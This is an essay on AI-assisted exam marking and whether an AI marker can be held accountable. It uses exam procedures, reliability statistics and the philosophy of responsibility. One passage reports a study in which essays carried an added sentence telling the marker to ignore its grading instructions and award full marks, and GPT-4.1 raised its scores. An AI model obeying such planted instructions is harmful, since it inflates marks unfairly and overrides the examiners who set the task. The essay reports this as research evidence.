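# Can an AI system be accountable for the grades it helps to give?

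## Marking with AI, and one disputed grade

AI-assisted marking is the use of a computer system to propose, check or comment on the marks that students receive for their work. Researchers have worked on automated essay scoring since the 1960s. *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper by Williamson that England's exam regulator Ofqual published in January 2026, describes it as well established in two international admissions tests, the GRE and TOEFL. Newer systems use large language models (LLMs), which are programs that have learned from vast quantities of text to predict how a passage continues. Anyone can give an LLM an essay and marking instructions in ordinary English and get back a mark with a paragraph of comments.

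One attraction of AI marking is the work it could save. In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, Copeland (2026) describes a university teacher with 50 economics essays of 1,500 words each. Reading every essay once and writing 200 words of feedback on each means reading and writing 85,000 words in total, for one assignment in one course. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on about 1,500 trial exam essays from Estonian schools. They found that the LLMs performed comparably to human raters and that their scores tended to fall within the human range. They still want trained assessors to keep responsibility for the final score.

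That condition raises a question about accountability that the agreement figures do not settle. A student with a bad mark may want somebody to explain it. A party is accountable when it must explain its conduct to another party that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. It is not obvious that marking well is enough to make an AI system accountable in this sense.

### How a script becomes a grade

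England's public exams are a convenient model because the regulator, Ofqual, publicly describes nearly every step. Pupils take GCSEs at about 16 and A levels at about 18, and universities make offers based on A level grades. For summer 2025, Ofqual counted more than 17 million scripts, around 73,000 examiner contracts and some 6.5 million results.

Marking starts with a task and a mark scheme, which sets out what earns marks. An objective scheme gives a single right answer. A points-based scheme lists things worth crediting, and the marker counts how many the student has produced. A levels-based scheme describes several standards of performance, and the marker picks the description that fits best, then chooses a mark within that level's range. Williamson points out that these schemes call for expert judgement at different stages. For a multiple-choice question, experts exercise their judgement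 when they write the question and the key, so any person or device that can read the tick can do the marking. For an essay, much of the judgement happens while somebody reads it.

Exam boards, which set and mark the papers, typically split scripts into single questions, so that one examiner marks many students' answers to the same question without knowing who wrote them. According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), examiners have on average 20 years' experience of teaching and ten of examining. Before marking begins, they go through standardisation, which trains them to mark in line with the principal examiner, and each must mark a sample of real answers to the required standard. Most boards that mark on screen keep testing examiners during marking by mixing in "seeds", which are answers whose marks senior examiners have agreed in advance. An examiner whose marks differ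 too much from the agreed ones may have to stop and retrain. When teachers mark coursework themselves, the board moderates their marking by checking a sample and adjusting the school's marks if they are too harsh or too generous.

After the marking, exam boards set the boundaries that convert marks into grades. *How GCSE and A level grading works* (2025) describes the procedure. Data on this year's students and earlier ones suggest where each boundary might lie, and senior examiners then compare scripts near those points with last year's scripts at the same grade. Schools Week reports that panels of four or five senior examiners meet to do this between late June and early August. The board awards grades only after this comparison.

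A school that suspects a mistake can ask for a review of marking, with a faster service for students whose university place depends on the outcome. It can then appeal formally to the board, and finally ask the regulator for a review. Ofqual's *Review of marking for GCSE, AS and A Level results* (2026) explains that the regulator checks whether the board followed its own procedures and does not re-mark anything. *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) reports that schools challenged 4.6% of the grades from summer 2025. Boards changed 1.1% of all grades, about a quarter of those challenged, and almost every change was upwards.

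### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a marking process gives the same work the same mark. Test theorists have a stricter version. They treat each observed mark *X* as a true score *T* plus an error, and define reliability as the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between students:

reliability = variance of *T* ÷ variance of *X*

A value of 1 would mean that luck played no part at all. Essay marking by humans falls short of that, and Estonia shows by how much in practice. Two examiners there mark each upper secondary essay without seeing the other's score, and the student gets the average. If the two differ by more than 30%, a third examiner reads it. In 2024, Karjus and colleagues report, 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed that third reading, and 60% of the 96 appeals led to a higher score. (Students who appeal are not a random sample, so the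 second figure can't stand for the whole cohort.)

Validity is how well the evidence supports what people take a mark to mean about a student and how they use it. A marking process can be reliable without being valid. A program that marked essays on length alone would give the same essay the same mark every time, and it might agree with examiners fairly often, since students with more to say tend to write more. But nobody should read its marks as evidence about the quality of an argument.

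### Where an AI system can come in

An AI system can take several places in this process, and boards can combine them:

- As sole marker, it produces the mark and no examiner reads the script. Ofqual's rules do not permit this for the qualifications it regulates.
- As first marker, it proposes a mark and an examiner reviews it. The examiner's formal adoption of the proposal is the sign-off.
- As parallel second marker, it marks the same script as an examiner, neither having seen the other's mark. The board may combine the two marks, or send the script to another examiner when they are far apart.
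- As checker, it contributes nothing to the mark itself. The examiner's mark stands unless a discrepancy prompts a second look, or a pattern of discrepancies sends the examiner back for training.
- As writer of feedback, it drafts the comments on work that somebody else may have marked.

AI marking saves the most work when people read the fewest responses. Williamson notes that if an examiner reviews every response after the system has marked it, the efficiency gain disappears. NCFE's *Using AI with confidence*, guidance from an English awarding body, still requires assessors to review all submissions in full and holds them fully accountable for the marks. It is unclear how much of that reading assessors do once they can see a proposed mark.

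The kind of system used in these places also matters, because two systems can give the same essay a 48 and have very little else in common.

The older sort is an engine that marks essays using measurable features of the text, such as the complexity of the vocabulary or the length of the response. Its designers choose the features, of which there may be more than a thousand, and fit a formula that comes as close as possible to the marks examiners have already given to a set of scripts. In a simple version, every feature has a weight, and a suitably trained person can work out from the weights which features lowered a particular essay's mark to 48. The engine gives that essay the same mark each time it is run. Its weakness is that it assesses the argument only through features that happen to accompany good arguments.

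An LLM can mark essays without anyone choosing features or training it on marked scripts. Karjus and colleagues put the official marking criteria and the essay into a single input, with an instruction to return a score and a short reason for it. The criteria included whether the title was captivating, which is hard to judge by counting words. This flexibility matters a great deal in England, where boards write new papers for every session and almost never try the questions out beforehand, so there is usually no stock of marked answers to train an engine on. But the mark comes from a calculation over what may be billions of adjustable numbers, and even the model's designers cannot readily trace why an essay got the mark it did. Supplying the mark scheme does not build it into the model. The same essay can get a different mark on a second run, sometimes even with the settings meant to prevent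 this. LLMs that developers have trained further on examiners' marks fall between the two sorts. They are steadier than a model working from instructions alone, but their marks are hardly easier to explain.

### A grade as a verdict

A grade describes a piece of work and gives an admissions tutor a rough idea of how well a student can write or calculate. It also changes the student's status, because the student has neither passed nor failed until the board issues the result.

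The philosopher J. L. Austin called utterances like this verdictives, after the verdicts of juries, arbitrators and umpires. They are the first of five rough groups into which *How to Do Things with Words*, a book based on his 1955 Harvard lectures, sorts the things people do in speaking. A verdictive delivers a finding, based on evidence or reasons, about a fact or value that is hard to be certain of. Austin's examples include "grade", "rank", "rate" and "assess".

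An official mark works like an umpire's call. When an umpire gives a batsman out, the batsman is out because of the umpire's official position, even if the call is wrong on the evidence. Similarly, a student cannot ignore a mark, because it counts even if the essay deserved better, but can dispute it because it is supposed to be correct. Austin adds that a verdict commits whoever gives it to being consistent with it and supporting it. For an examiner, this would presumably mean treating the next essay of the same quality alike and being able to explain the mark if asked.

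Austin distinguished verdicts from exercitives, in which a speaker exercises a power, such as appointing, sentencing or awarding. An exercitive, he wrote, "is an award as opposed to an assessment", and he pointed to the difference between assessing damages and awarding them. Exams involve the same distinction. The examiner assesses the essay, the board awards the grade based on that assessment, and a university then uses its own power to give or refuse a place.

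### Predicting a mark and awarding one

A number from an AI system need not be either of these acts. Williamson borrows from earlier work on essay scoring a list of four claims one might make for an automated mark: that it predicts the mark an examiner would have given, that it complements the examiner's mark, that it replicates what examiners do, or that it improves on what they do. Prediction is the modest claim, since it leaves open how the system arrives at the number. It is also the only claim supported if the only evidence is that the system's marks agree with examiners' marks. An LLM working from a mark scheme is an awkward case because nobody trained it to predict examiners' marks, yet the case for trusting its marks still depends heavily on comparing them with human ones.

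A prediction and a verdict can be wrong for different reasons. If an examiner gives an essay 55, the prediction that she would give it 48 is false whatever the essay deserves, whereas the verdict that the essay is worth 48 is false only if it is worth some other mark, even if every examiner in the country would have given it 48. Predicting a verdict is also not the same as giving one, just as a spectator who foresees all of an umpire's decisions has not made any of them.

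A number becomes the mark when a body with the authority to award marks adopts it, or has ruled in advance that the machine's output will stand. Accuracy does not separate a prediction from an award, since boards check human examiners by agreement too, using seeds to test whether an examiner's marks are close to those senior colleagues chose. A person also need not be present at the moment of marking, as machines already settle marks on multiple-choice papers without objection. Williamson goes further and holds that no current AI system exercises academic judgement at all, because that would take thought about another person's thinking. One can reject her view and still distinguish a prediction from an award.

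### The essay that got 48

Suppose an essay is marked out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. An AI system proposes 48, and an examiner signs it off. The student fails by two marks and loses a university place. This is a high-stakes assessment because its result decides something important, such as a university place, a qualification or a licence to practise. Later, a new reader gives the same essay 54, and the student asks who is accountable for the first mark.

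The 54 does not prove that the 48 was wrong. Essays often have a range of legitimate marks, and a gap of six is less unusual than it looks. Suppose, using invented but generous figures, that marks on this exam have a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.9, and that all the error comes from marking. The error in one mark then has a standard deviation of about 3.2. If the errors follow a bell curve, roughly 18% of pairs of independent markings will differ by six marks or more.

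Procedure matters as much as the readings do. If these two marks had come from Estonia's pair of blind examiners, the student would have received the average, 51, and passed. In England, reviewers may change a mark only if they find a marking error, under a change Ofqual announced in 2016 in *Fairness at the heart of proposed changes to marking reviews and appeals*. A reviewer who would have given 54 may therefore have to leave the 48 unchanged.

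The student is asking for more than a different mark. Someone ought to be able to defend the 48 to the student, who lost a place over it, or, if it was a mistake, take responsibility and correct it. But the examiner can point to the system, whose developer never saw the essay, and the board can point to the examiner's sign-off. Aloisi (2023), then head of research at the exam board AQA, anticipated this problem in *AI and exam marking*. He asked whether the teacher, the school or the developer would be at fault for harm done by automated marking software, and worried that people would blame "the system" while no individual or organisation could be held to account.

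The student's question therefore divides in two. Could the AI system itself answer for the 48? And if it could not, who must?

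## What it means to be accountable

Accountability began as a kind of bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required England's landholders to give a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed it in the Domesday Books. Bovens (2007), a Dutch scholar of public administration, points out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a paper about the European Union, that the relationship has since almost reversed, and citizens now expect an account from the authorities. He complains that people use "accountability" for nearly anything good about an institution, including openness, fairness and efficiency. He wants a definition narrow enough to check whether a particular official or agency is accountable.

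Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the essay that got 48, the actor could be the examiner or the exam board, because Bovens allows organisations as well as people to be actors. The forum could be the student, an appeal panel, a court or the regulator, Ofqual. One actor often faces several forums that apply different criteria. The student wants to know what was wrong with the essay, whereas Ofqual looks only at the board's procedures.

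A person giving an account must be obliged to give it. An examiner who talks about her marking at a party isn't giving an account, because she could have kept quiet. Explaining also takes more than informing. A student who is told "You got 9 out of 20 for argument" still doesn't know why the argument was worth 9. The forum must also be able to ask further questions, so a standard letter that allows no reply isn't enough.

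People disagree most about the consequences. Some think it is enough that the actor reports, justifies and debates. Bovens sides with those who also require the possibility of a sanction, since otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen get problems fixed without being able to punish anyone, and because a forum may approve of what it hears. A consequence can be a fine, a resignation or bad publicity, and a body other than the forum may impose it. It only has to be possible, so an examiner whose marks survive every check is still accountable.

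Bovens also counts the forum's blocking or amending of the actor's decision as a consequence. This test is lenient. An appeal panel can raise a mark from 48 to 54 as easily when a machine gave it as when an examiner did, so the change alone cannot show that the machine was accountable.

### Cause, blame, payment, role and openness

Several other ideas sit close to accountability, and a disputed mark can involve all of them at once.

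A person can be accountable for a grade without being to blame for it. Suppose a scanner loses the last page of an essay, and an examiner who has no reason to suspect this gives the essay a low mark. She helped to cause the low mark, but it would be odd to blame her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* uses a similar case to distinguish causing an outcome from being morally responsible for it, in which someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. The examiner may still be accountable, because the board can ask her what she read and she has to tell it. Blame can also exist without accountability. If a teacher marks down a pupil out of spite, in a school where nobody can query a mark, the teacher deserves blame but doesn't have to explain the mark to anyone.

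Liability is a legal duty to pay or put something right. If a board's contract with schools requires it to refund the fee whenever a review raises a grade, it owes the money even if everyone took proper care, and it doesn't have to explain anything.

The duties of a role mostly concern the future. A principal examiner has a duty to keep the standard of marking steady from the day the board appoints her, before anyone has marked a script. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such duties prospective responsibility and distinguishes them from retrospective responsibility, which concerns what a person has already done. Bovens treats accountability as retrospective. Roles still matter, since they often settle who will have to answer later. But a board that gives a program the role of "second marker" has decided only how the program's number will be used, and not yet who must explain it.

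Transparency is the easiest of these to mistake for accountability. A board could publish its mark scheme, the instructions it gives an LLM and the system's error rates. The student could read all of it and still have nobody to ask about the 48. Bovens regards openness as an important precondition of accountability, but it isn't enough, because no particular forum has to scrutinise what the board publishes. Control isn't enough either, because a developer can control a marking system by rewriting its instructions without getting any account from it.

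### Four test cases

A thermometer in a school sickroom reads 39°C, and a healthy pupil goes home and misses her exam. The nurse can take the temperature again, decide that the thermometer is faulty and throw it away. This looks surprisingly like questioning, judgement and consequences. But the thermometer had no obligation to justify the 39 and could not have met one, so it fails Bovens's definition. The person to ask is whoever should have checked it. (An LLM is a harder case, since it will produce an explanation on request.)

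A trainee marker is accountable to her team leader even if she is the worst marker on the paper, because the team leader can ask why she gave an answer 12 and not 15, and can stop her marking until she has retrained. She probably doesn't answer to the student, because the board does that. Bovens describes organisations in which the people in the middle are actor and forum in turn. The team leader is the forum when questioning the trainee and the actor when answering to the principal examiner.

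Suppose instead that an experienced examiner signs off the 48 in June and dies in July, and the student complains in August. The examiner can no longer explain the mark, take questions or face consequences, though the mark and her conduct are unchanged. Other people can still judge what she did. Talbert (2016), reviewing *Responsibility from the Margins*, a book by the philosopher David Shoemaker, observes that people feel angry blame towards the dead, who cannot recognise the wrong they did. So moral responsibility can outlast accountability, as it does here. The board still owes the student an answer, and it can ask a colleague to reread the essay. But if the colleague defends the 48, she gives her own reasons, which may not be the dead examiner's.

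The exam board is accountable under Bovens's definition, even though the board itself has never read an essay and has no feelings. It has records, money to lose, staff who can speak for it and a regulator to answer to. Bovens notes that outsiders often struggle to work out which official did what, and that courts and other forums can avoid this problem by calling the whole organisation to account. A board can meet his definition whether or not anyone can morally blame it.

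If an organisation such as the board can be accountable, then we can't rule out an accountable AI marker just because it isn't a human being. But the board explains itself through people who understand the question and can reply to the next one. An AI system would have to do this itself or rely on people too, and if it relies on people, they may be the ones giving the account.

### Two meanings of "accountable AI"

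Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies a definition close to Bovens's to AI. He represents accountability as a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability for each possible move between them. A user first delegates a task to an AI agent. A forum then requests an explanation, receives a response, debates it, reaches a judgement and imposes a sanction. In the last state, somebody updates the AI. The process can loop back, for instance when the forum needs to ask for more information before it can reach a judgement. Kun insists that there is no accountability without sanctions, but he thinks their purpose is to protect people from future harm, which is why he gives updates their own state.

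In the case of the disputed essay, the board delegates the marking to a system, and the student then asks why the essay got 48. It is less clear who responds.

Kun calls the party that responds the "agent", but he uses the word for two different things. At first the agent is the AI, and he complains that people cannot question today's systems, discuss anything with them or sanction them. In his remedy, though, the forum questions "a responsible party" about the AI, and in the next sentence he writes "the responsible party (or agent)". His examples of those who answer are developers, companies and policymakers. At the end of the chain the agent is the AI again, because somebody updates the AI. In the essay's case, the board might explain the mark and pay for a new marking while the developer adjusts the system, so the party that answers would be different from the thing that changes.

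The same division appears in Kun's example of accountability done well. In 2020, Wilson and colleagues audited pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with models trained for each client. The company tested its models against the four-fifths rule, under which a selection process does harm if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The auditors checked whether the company had implemented the test correctly and whether it had misused demographic data in training. Employees took them through the code, and the company had 30 days to deal with any bad findings before publication. It passed, with some qualifications. Kun remarks that the audit skipped the debate. It also seems important that the auditors inspected the model but questioned the staff, and that nobody expected the model to defend itself.

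"Accountable AI" can therefore mean a system that lets people hold its makers and users to account for what it does. Logs, records of which version ran and a named contact all help with this. A thermometer could be accountable in this sense if the school recorded who calibrated it. The phrase can also mean that people hold the system itself to account, in the role Bovens gives the actor. Most of Kun's proposals serve the first kind of accountability, although his title is about the second.

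Discussions of marking can easily confuse the two meanings. Kun quotes Sal Khan, the founder of the online teaching organisation Khan Academy, who claims that in evaluating students' work "AI can be auditable and accountable in ways that human[s] ... often aren't". The claim about auditing is plausible, because a tester can run the same essay through a system a thousand times under different names, which no human examiner would agree to. Khan's comparison with humans also suggests that the AI itself will answer for the evaluation. Yet according to Kun, part of Khan's proposal is to use AI as an extra check that makes educators more accountable to students. In that case the educator is the actor who must answer, and the AI helps someone else question the educator.

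This can go badly when nobody can explain the check. Kun's counterexample is the Houston school district, which used a proprietary algorithm to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to students' progress on standardised tests. The district held teachers to account with these scores, which influenced dismissals and merit pay, but neither the district nor the teachers could find out how the software calculated them. The teachers won in court about a decade after the district began using the algorithm.

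A policy could be ambiguous in the same way. If an exam board promised that "our AI marking is accountable", a student might reasonably expect the system to answer for the 48, while the board might mean only that it keeps good records. NCFE avoids this ambiguity in its guidance by saying that the assessors are accountable.

Calling an AI system accountable is probably harmless shorthand as long as a person is there to answer for it. People call a dog guilty when its owner will pay for the damage, and Kun suggests learning from the way people hold "animals, and their owners, accountable". The shorthand does harm when the board points to the system and the student has nobody else to ask.

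### Three senses of responsibility

People can hold an AI system itself to account only if it can bear responsibility in some sense. Philosophers have mostly discussed the senses of responsibility with people in mind. Gary Watson distinguished two of them in his 1996 paper "Two Faces of Responsibility".

The first is attributability. In *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Levy restates Watson's idea that an action is attributable to someone if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. If an examiner consistently prefers daring arguments to tidy ones, her generous mark for a daring essay is attributable to her in this sense. A mark she mistypes is not, at least if the error was a pure slip.

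Watson called the second sense accountability, and he meant something narrower than Bovens does. A person is accountable in Watson's sense if others can fairly blame or sanction her for what she did. This takes more than attributability. Susan Wolf had argued that people whose values come from a traumatic childhood may be responsible only in a superficial way. Watson replied that their cruelty can still show something morally important about them, but he agreed that their history may be a reason to moderate the blame. Bovens asks whether an arrangement for giving accounts exists, and one can answer that without deciding whether anybody deserves blame.

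Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added a third sense, answerability. A person is answerable if others can assess and respond to the reasons she takes to justify her action. Talbert explains that Shoemaker's later book ties each sense to something people care about in one another. Attributability concerns character, and the fitting responses are admiration and disdain. Answerability concerns judgement and requires that the person can say why she did one thing instead of another. An examiner would need to say why she gave 48 and not 52, which is harder than listing the essay's faults. Accountability, in the narrow sense, concerns the regard people show for others, and the fitting responses are anger and gratitude. Shoemaker thinks that someone who feels this kind of anger demands acknowledgement of the injury, so the anger is out of place towards a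 person who lacks the empathy to give it.

On this view, a person can be responsible in one sense and not in another. Shoemaker argues that a psychopath can deserve contempt for his cruelty, but not the anger that demands acknowledgement. Talbert doubts that blame always seeks acknowledgement, and it counts in his favour that we blame the dead, who cannot give it.

Smith (2012), in a reply also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She takes up two of Shoemaker's stories about a married couple. In one, George gives Martha carnations every anniversary, despite her hints that she would like something else, and she is privately disappointed. In the other, he has affairs and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker says that George is merely answerable for the carnations but accountable for the affairs.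 Smith changes the first story so that Martha loses her temper about the flowers. George has done the same thing as before, so it would be strange if her anger gave him a new kind of responsibility. Smith thinks the affairs deserve a harsher response simply because they are worse. She also denies that attributability without answerability is responsibility at all. A compulsive disorder may explain much of what someone does, but people don't normally hold that person responsible for it.

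Smith seems right about George, who can both give his reasons and understand why Martha is hurt. The story is less helpful for someone who can do only one of these. Shoemaker is interested in such cases, and an AI marker may be one. On Smith's view, a system that is not answerable for the 48 is not morally responsible for it in any way, but on Shoemaker's it could still be responsible in another sense. It is therefore safer to test the system against each sense: whether the 48 expresses any commitment of the system's own, whether anyone can ask it for the reasons on which it acted, and whether blaming or sanctioning it would make sense.

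## Whether reliability can make a marker accountable

Studies of AI marking mostly measure how closely a system's marks agree with examiners' marks, or with its own marks on another day. This is simpler than studying responsibility, which they mostly leave aside. Some of the results are now very good. Examiners are accountable for their marks, but marking as consistently as they do may not be enough to make a system accountable too.

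### What the figures measure

Several statistics go by the name of reliability, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

Exact agreement is the share of scripts on which two markers give the same mark. It is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how many marks are possible. Two markers who nearly always agree on whether an essay passes may rarely give the same mark out of 100.

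Correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together. It can reach its maximum of 1 even if the AI system gives every essay five marks more than the examiner. Researchers therefore also report the bias, which is the average difference between the two sets of marks, and the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the differences, ignoring their direction.

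Test-retest consistency is how closely a system's grades match when it marks the same scripts twice. Researchers often measure it with an intraclass correlation, for which 1 again means perfect consistency. This measure doesn't penalise a system for making the same mistakes both times.

Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that two markers would reach by luck. Suppose an examiner and an AI system each decide whether 100 scripts pass:

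| | AI passes | AI fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner passes | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Examiner fails | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 90 scripts, so the observed agreement *p*ₒ is 0.90. But each of them passes 85% of the scripts, and two markers who passed 85% at random would often agree too. Both would pass a given script with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, and both would fail it with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, so the chance agreement *p*ₑ is 0.745. Kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that the markers achieve:

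κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

Because most scripts pass, the 90% agreement between the AI system and the examiner makes the system look more reliable than it is. The system failed 15 students, and the examiner would have passed five of them. A student the system failed should care more about this one-in-three disagreement than about the overall agreement rate.

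The same gap appears in real data. For *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), one researcher checked an LLM's grading of essays by 100 participants. The researcher and the LLM agreed 94.7% of the time on whether an essay contained a particular argument, but the average kappa was 0.76.

For marks on a scale, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With *k* possible marks, a disagreement between marks *i* and *j* has the weight *w* = (*i* − *j*)² ÷ (*k* − 1)². Weighted kappa is 1 minus the total weighted disagreement observed, divided by the total expected by chance. This weighting is sensible for judging a system as a whole, but on a scale from 0 to 100, a two-mark disagreement has a weight of only 0.0004, even if it decides whether somebody passes.

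### How well AI systems now do

Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, tested LLMs on 32,534 answers to GCSE mock questions in English, maths and the sciences. Two qualified examiners had marked each answer independently. In English, agreement between the examiners, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.65, and the best model's average agreement with them was 0.75. The corresponding figures were 0.84 and 0.86 in maths, and 0.69 and 0.74 in science. The English result comes from only eight questions, and all three researchers work for Medly AI, the company whose mock exams they used.

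A model can agree with two examiners better than they agree with each other just by being more consistent, without any special insight into essays. If the examiners' marks correlate at 0.65, a marker with no random error would correlate with each of them at about 0.81, the square root of 0.65, because only one of the two marks in each comparison would contain error. Weighted kappa behaves much like a correlation if the markers' averages and spreads are similar.

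*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) tested AI marking in conditions closer to a working exam. Claude Code is a tool from the AI company Anthropic that can open files and carry out long tasks by itself. AlGhamdi, who teaches computer graphics at a Saudi university, used it to mark 60 students' handwritten midterm exams out of 20. AlGhamdi also marked 20 of the papers without seeing the AI marks. On those papers, Claude Code's marks had a correlation of 0.97 with AlGhamdi's and a mean absolute error of 0.85 marks, and were 0.68 marks higher on average. Claude Code marked another 15 papers twice, a week apart, with an intraclass correlation of 0.96, and no paper changed grade.

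These figures are impressive, but AlGhamdi re-examined the disagreements between the two sets of marks and revised 18 of the 440 individual marks before calculating the 0.97 agreement. Eight of the revisions raised a human mark to match the AI mark, and seven overrode the AI. This is a sensible way to find the right mark, but it makes the original agreement look better than it was. On the other 15 papers, where AlGhamdi made no such revisions, Claude Code was more generous than the lecturer by 1.18 marks on the first run and 1.37 on the second, equivalent to six or seven marks out of 100. AlGhamdi notes that "a system can be reliably wrong", and here the system was consistent with itself but differed from the only human marker in the study.

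Two of the questions show how this can happen. They asked students to respond to a friend's misleading advice about refresh rates and frame rates. Claude Code tended to give marks for defining the technical terms even when the student did not address the advice. The weighted kappas on these questions were 0.26 and 0.15.

A system's fails can also be much less trustworthy than its passes. AlGhamdi describes a study in which Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk used GPT-4 to grade 252 thermodynamics exams. About 95% of the students it passed deserved to pass, but it passed only about half of all the students who deserved to.

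The Estonian results are mixed. Karjus and colleagues compared the models' totals, on a scale from 0 to 27, with the average of two assessors' marks. The mean absolute error ranged from 2.66 to 4.97 marks. GPT-4.1 gave the older pupils' essays 4.68 marks too many on average, and telling it to be stricter only reduced this to 4.27. Karjus and colleagues conclude that the models always stayed within the human range, but in their results only 36% to 68% of the totals did. The range was also generous, because it ran from the sum of the lower of the two assessors' marks on each criterion to the sum of the higher. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

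Performance also depends on the task. Khan, Liow and Ang (2025), in *Human or AI?*, used a version of GPT-4o to score posters in which design students mapped a user's experience of a product or service. Its scores agreed poorly with the instructor's on empathy and on identifying the user's problems, and somewhat better on visual communication. A good kappa on GCSE science is therefore weak evidence that a system will mark a design project reliably.

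### Why agreement is not enough for validity

Agreement with examiners supports the validity of AI marks only as far as the examiners' own marks are valid. Williamson points out that the evidence for human marking therefore often limits how strong the case for an AI marker can be. But she thinks even valid human marks and close agreement would not be enough, because two sets of marks can agree while measuring different things. Without further evidence, she notes, nobody could tell whether an AI system had based its mark on only the first half of an essay. Most students probably write about equally well in both halves, so such a system might often agree with examiners, but it would give the wrong mark to a student who saved the best argument for the end.

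This example also shows why disagreements with an AI system can matter more than disagreements between examiners. When two examiners differ, it is usually because of a quirk in one of them. An AI system may differ from examiners systematically, perhaps because it is more sensitive to spelling, and then the same kind of student repeatedly loses marks. Average agreement could still be high if there are few such students.

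High agreement on ordinary essays is also poor evidence of how a marker will handle unusual ones. Karjus and colleagues ended 100 essays with an added sentence telling the marker to ignore the grading instructions and award full marks. GPT-4.1 raised its marks by an average of 6.43 out of 27. An examiner would presumably have ignored the sentence or objected to it.

Sometimes the mark scheme doesn't settle how an answer should be marked. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave three examiners and 26 LLMs the same 15 answers to questions in the style of the Thai bar exam. All of them roughly agreed on ten answers. The other five answered a question for which the official rules left open how to mark a correct conclusion that omits the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers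 6 to 8 marks out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Most of the LLMs marked like the first two, and none consistently marked like the third. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa that can handle more than two markers, was 0.77 for three leading models and only 0.36 for the three examiners.

The sample is small, and the third examiner may have been too harsh, but the models' agreement can't establish that. The rules permitted both readings, so somebody with authority over the exam has to decide which one markers should use and be able to defend the choice.

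None of this makes AI marks invalid. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) offer some of the further evidence that Williamson wants. Their company, No More Marking, asks human and AI judges which of two pieces of writing is better. In creative writing, the AI judges agree with human judges 82–83% of the time, while two humans agree about 85% of the time. The AI results also show children improving quickly at first and more slowly as they grow older, as researchers expect. These are a provider's own data, but other people could repeat the tests, and enough evidence of this kind might justify trusting AI marks in a particular exam. However, the student with the 48 also wants to know who will defend the marks, and evidence about the marks doesn't answer that question.

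### The argument from reliability

The case against treating a reliable marker as an accountable one is short:

1. Reliability is a property of a pattern of outputs.
2. Accountability is a standing toward a forum.
3. A thing can have the first without the second.
4. So raising the first does not by itself supply the second.

The first premise is hard to deny, because anyone with a spreadsheet of marks can calculate all the statistics above without knowing whether people or machines produced the marks. The second premise summarizes Bovens's definition, and a spreadsheet of marks can't show who has a duty to explain them.

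The models that Fox and colleagues tested illustrate the third premise. The researchers allowed each model to return only a whole number, so even the best model, which agreed with examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other, gave no reasons for its marks. Reliability beyond what LLMs have reached so far would not by itself make a marker accountable either. A machine that reads multiple-choice answer sheets is about as reliable as a marker can be, and it doesn't owe anybody an explanation. A marker can also be accountable without being reliable, like the bad trainee marker who still answers to her team leader.

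The words "by itself" matter in the conclusion because an AI system might become accountable in some other way, and whatever makes it more reliable might also change other things about it.

### Objections

An AI marker that never made a mistake, so that its marks were valid as well as consistent, would still not be accountable, because having nothing to answer for is different from being able to answer. Perfect marking might partly remove the need for accountability, but students can reasonably ask about marks that are right. A student whose essay deserved its 48 may still want to know why, and a good explanation would help with the next essay. Somebody would also have to check that the marker never made mistakes, and the Thai answers show that a mark may not be definitely right or wrong until somebody settles what the mark scheme requires.

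The second objection is that the training that makes an AI system a better marker may also give it the capacities that accountability needs. Marking an argument well may require following it, and a system that can follow an argument may be able to defend its opinion of it. Some evidence supports this. AlGhamdi judged 95% of Claude Code's comments on the students' answers to be accurate, although the comments on drawings were much worse.

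The argument can't rule this out. But if it happened, the new capacities would make the system accountable, and agreement figures would be a poor way to detect them. Fox and colleagues found that small, cheap models agreed with examiners about as well as large ones, with step-by-step reasoning switched off in every model but one. In the Thai study, eight of the LLMs also sat the exam as candidates, and the quality of their answers did not predict which examiners they would agree with as markers. These results don't show that the models lack the relevant capacities, since even a small LLM can do many things besides marking. But they do suggest that anyone who thinks an AI system can act for reasons, or understand a complaint, should test for that directly rather than infer it from a kappa.

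A student might be impatient with this concern for accountability, because students want the right mark and the university place, and having somebody to blame provides neither. Suppose that examiners get 5% of 10,000 scripts seriously wrong and an AI system gets only 2% seriously wrong. The examiners make 500 serious mistakes and the system makes 200. If students could appeal against the examiners but not against the system, appeals would have to correct 300 mistakes for the examiners to match the system. English boards changed 1.1% of grades after summer 2025, which would be only 110 in 10,000. A student who didn't yet know which marks would be wrong might sensibly choose the system.

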